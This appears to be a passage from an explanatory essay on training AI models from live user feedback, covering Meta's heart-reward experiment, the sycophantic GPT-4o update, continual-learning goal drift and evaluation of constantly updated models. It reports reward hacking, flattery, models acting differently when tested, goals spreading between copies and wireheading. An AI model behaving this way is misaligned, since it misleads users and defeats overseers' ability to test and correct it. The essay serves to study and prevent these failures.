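In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), Meta trained a reward model to predict whether a reply from its Meta AI chatbot would receive a Love reaction, a heart that users gave to about one message in 1,000. The company then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, keeping the reward's weights on helpfulness and safety the same and varying its weight on predicted hearts.

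| Weight on hearts | Change in Love reactions | Replies containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% | – |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

The Love reactions come from a live A/B test with at least a million prompts per version. Even with that many prompts, the smaller gain is uncertain, because its 95% interval runs from about 7 to 187 extra Love reactions per million messages.

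People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The model with the highest weight on hearts said goodbye over and over to a user who had typed gibberish. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. Han and colleagues counted hearts per message, so some of the measured gain may come from shorter conversations rather than more hearts. A user who leaves one heart after ten messages has a rate of 10%, but if the chatbot ends the conversation after five, the same single heart gives a rate of 20%.

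A moving standard can't easily explain the chatbot's goodbyes, because the reward model stayed fixed during training and a KL penalty held the chatbot near its starting version. The reward was wrong from the start, since a heart can mean "thank you, I'm leaving" as well as "this helped". The reward model did predict hearts well, and across ten earlier chatbots its scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the hearts they received. But nobody had trained those chatbots to earn hearts, so the correlation couldn't show what that training would do.

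### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually, including fresher data, better use of memory, and an added reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had limited flattery.

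Changing the weights on reward signals can lead a system to favor flattery even if its users stay the same. Suppose a plain answer scores 8 on the primary signal and 5 on thumbs-up feedback, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 8. If thumbs-up feedback has 20% of the total weight, the plain answer scores higher overall, 7.4 to 6.4. At 50%, the flattering answer scores higher, 7 to 6.5.

The update's offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but no test before release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI decided to launch because of the users' response. Two days later, the sycophancy was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

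In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve. This is compatible with a moving reference point. A user might enjoy the first compliment and be tired of the twentieth, so an early thumbs-up would poorly predict her later satisfaction. But this could only explain why the rating was misleading. The model flattered because flattery earned more reward during training, whether or not people would later tire of it.

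This was also a discrete release, so people's delight at being flattered could not change the weights further. The developers made the new version promote approval more than the old one in a single step, by changing the reward. They could undo this quickly because they still had the earlier model.

### Newer deployments

Cursor has kept developing these methods, and its product is now called Grok Build, according to *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026). For Composer 2.5, Cursor added text feedback because a single reward for a session of hundreds of thousands of tokens makes it hard to tell which step deserves credit or blame. Jackson and colleagues expect user feedback to become rarer as agents work alone for hours, but also clearer, since people will judge a finished job instead of one edit.

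Users' behaviour also shapes newer systems outside programming. In *AIGQ*, Xu, Geng and colleagues (2026) use a variant of GRPO to train a language model that suggests searches on the home page of Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. Part of the reward is the chance of a click, as predicted by the site's live ranking model. In large A/B tests on the site, the system increased user engagement. The ranking model has learned from users' behaviour, so if shoppers get bored with a kind of suggestion and the ranking model learns this, the reward for that suggestion will fall. The standard is therefore more likely to move at Taobao than at Meta.

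Other announcements are less clear about how the system is updated. Riley (2026), in *Kore.ai launches Autoloop to keep tuning enterprise AI agents*, reports on a product that keeps adjusting companies' agents after launch, but the adjustments could equally be to the agents' instructions or to their weights. Basenor's *Grok 4.2 Public Beta Live*, a post on a shop's blog, relays Elon Musk's February 2026 promise of weekly improvements based on use and feedback. Ordinary retraining could produce such improvements.

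### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues think live training makes reward hacking more likely but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users want their work done, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report". The researchers add that a model that earns more reward is a better model, provided the reward truly captures what users want.

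The argument depends mostly on that condition, and the evidence for it is mixed. The developers report that they caught the excess of questions through monitoring, not complaints. Meta's users gave more hearts to the version that kept saying goodbye. People in OpenAI's A/B test liked the flattering model, though the problem emerged within two days of full release. Users probably expose failures that get in their way. They are less likely to report ones they enjoy or can't see, such as the false booking confirmations that Williams and colleagues' simulated users rewarded.

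Users also change what they ask for. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an example in which 100 people use each of two models to write a routine email. Those who get an unusable draft leave, those who get a generic one ask for another routine email, and those who get an excellent one try something difficult. Both models produce a usable first draft 90% of the time, but Model B's drafts are excellent far more often.

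| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Usable drafts, routine emails | 90% | 90% |
| Usable drafts, difficult emails | 30% | 70% |
| Second requests, routine | 80 | 10 |
| Second requests, difficult | 10 | 80 |
| Usable drafts, all second requests | 83% | 72% |

Model B is at least as good on both kinds of email, so a benchmark that gave both models the same requests would never rank it lower. A live test ranks it lower because people trust it with harder work. A model could likewise raise its score by steering people towards easy requests. The fall in dissatisfied messages to Composer might mean that it worked better or that programmers had stopped giving it difficult jobs. Li's example is a hypothetical calculation, but it shows why a company should report success separately for each kind of request.

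Model B's score is falling because its users have learned what the model can do. Their standard for a usable email hasn't changed, but a developer could easily blame the drop on users becoming harder to please.

There is still a good argument for live data. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says the model can sometimes tell a fake environment from a real one, and that it behaves differently in training than in production.

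### How goals could change after release

The failures so far involve narrow habits, which developers found and corrected. In *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, Subramani and colleagues describe three ways a model's broader goals might change.

The first is that developers lose control over what the model generalises from. Before release they can remove training tasks that reward bad behaviour. Afterwards the model learns from whatever job it has, and it will tend to become the kind of agent that does well at it. They compare this to employees rewarded for billable hours, some of whom become less honest about their time. Composer's broken calls are a small example of the first step, since the model learned something that its reward encouraged but its developers did not want. Cursor's post has no evidence on whether such habits spread into other areas.

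The second route is reflection. An assistant instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest will meet cases where these conflict, and it might resolve them by ranking one above the others. A chatbot without memory loses that ranking when the conversation ends, but an agent that saves it in notes or in its weights will apply it to later tasks. Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that several other researchers disagree with them about whether agents will reflect in this way. An agent can ask how to reach a goal without asking whether the goal is worth reaching. They reply that planning already involves questioning smaller goals, so the habit will exist, and that developers sometimes encourage reflection on larger ones. This makes the route plausible, but it doesn't show how often reflection would lead to a worse goal instead of a more consistent version of the old one.

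The third route is shared memory. If many copies of a model read and write the same notes, one copy's goals can spread to the others. Subramani and colleagues take up Alex Mallen's argument that goals that include a wish for lasting influence are the most likely to spread, because they give a copy a reason to influence its successors. The known cases so far are indirect, with some chatbot personas persuading people to post text online that brings out the same persona in other chats. The earlier memory experiments showed that stored experience can make an agent less cautious, but did not test whether a goal spreads from one copy to another.

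None of these routes requires a moving reference point. All of them become more dangerous if updates can move the model any distance from the version that developers tested, and if nobody can read what it has learned. Subramani and colleagues think companies may keep such models mostly for internal use, though competition from open models could change that.

Continual learning could also help, because developers could retrain a model soon after it misbehaved in a new situation, much as Cursor corrected its reward functions. One reader replied that an agent and its overseer might improve together, which would make it harder for the agent to exploit the overseer's biases. The reader also objected that the post had left out wireheading, in which an agent takes control of its own reward. One of the post's writers agreed that wireheading deserved a mention, but pointed out that a model could also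 wirehead in ordinary training, and that a model that learns on the job need not have access to its reward mechanism. If the agent did gain access, it might also be able to alter a reference point there, like the robot that erased its own expectations.

### Testing a model that keeps changing

At one version every five hours, Composer could go through about 1,750 versions a year, and a week-long evaluation of one version would finish about 33 versions later. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that evaluations of such systems expire, partly because refusals may erode. The coding assistant in its hypothetical example might also learn how to exploit software flaws from security researchers who discuss them for legitimate reasons. It might learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions that testers ask and be more careful when it sees them. Continuous testing could make this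 worse if the testers' sessions feed into its training.

Cursor's checks on each version may not catch a slow decline, because the testers' reference point can move as well. Suppose each version refuses 0.5% fewer dangerous requests than the last, a change too small for the tests to detect. After 100 versions, or about three weeks at Composer's fastest pace, the refusal rate would be 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 61%, of its original level, although no version looked significantly worse than the one before it. Comparing every version with the first one that passed would reveal the decline much sooner.

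The Initiative proposes a similar limit on how far a model may move from its evaluated state, with new tests whenever it goes too far. An average distance can hide a change on rare prompts, so dangerous requests would need separate measurements. The Initiative also suggests detailed logs of what a model has learned, a frozen part of the model that holds safety behaviour, and continuous monitoring by regulators. It would like tools that check after every batch of updates whether the internal mechanisms behind refusal are still there, but says mature methods for this do not exist.

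For ordinary behaviour, developers now have a better test than they had in 2025. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking recent conversations, removing the old model's last reply and having the new model write one. OpenAI used about 1.3 million conversations to predict how often GPT-5-series models would misbehave in various ways. The typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, and the largest errors were roughly ten times as big. The models also rarely recognised that they were being tested. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real ones and nearly all of the traditional tests.

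The method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At Cursor Tab's volume, behaviour at that rate would still occur 2,000 times a day. The method also replays what people said to the old model, so it compares models on the same requests but can't show how users would respond to the new one. OpenAI found that imperfect simulation caused more of the method's errors than changes in what people asked did, and that using recent conversations reduced the errors from those changes. Both findings come from separate releases of models with fixed weights.

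Long-term memory is harder to simulate. Subramani and colleagues point out that testers could fill an agent's memory with invented notes, but these would lack the chains of cause and effect that build up over months of real work. Testing copies of the agent at intervals after release would avoid this problem, but it would be expensive.

None of these tests would show whether a change in ratings came from the model or from its users. To find out, a company could keep a frozen copy of the version it first tested and assign some users to it at random. After a few months, it would also occasionally show the frozen copy's suggestions to people who normally get the live model. Suppose those people accept 24% of them, while people who have only used the frozen copy accept 30% of the same kind of suggestion. Both groups are seeing suggestions from the same model, so the gap must come from what they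 have got used to. The company could then give both models the same recorded requests to see whether the live model has changed too.
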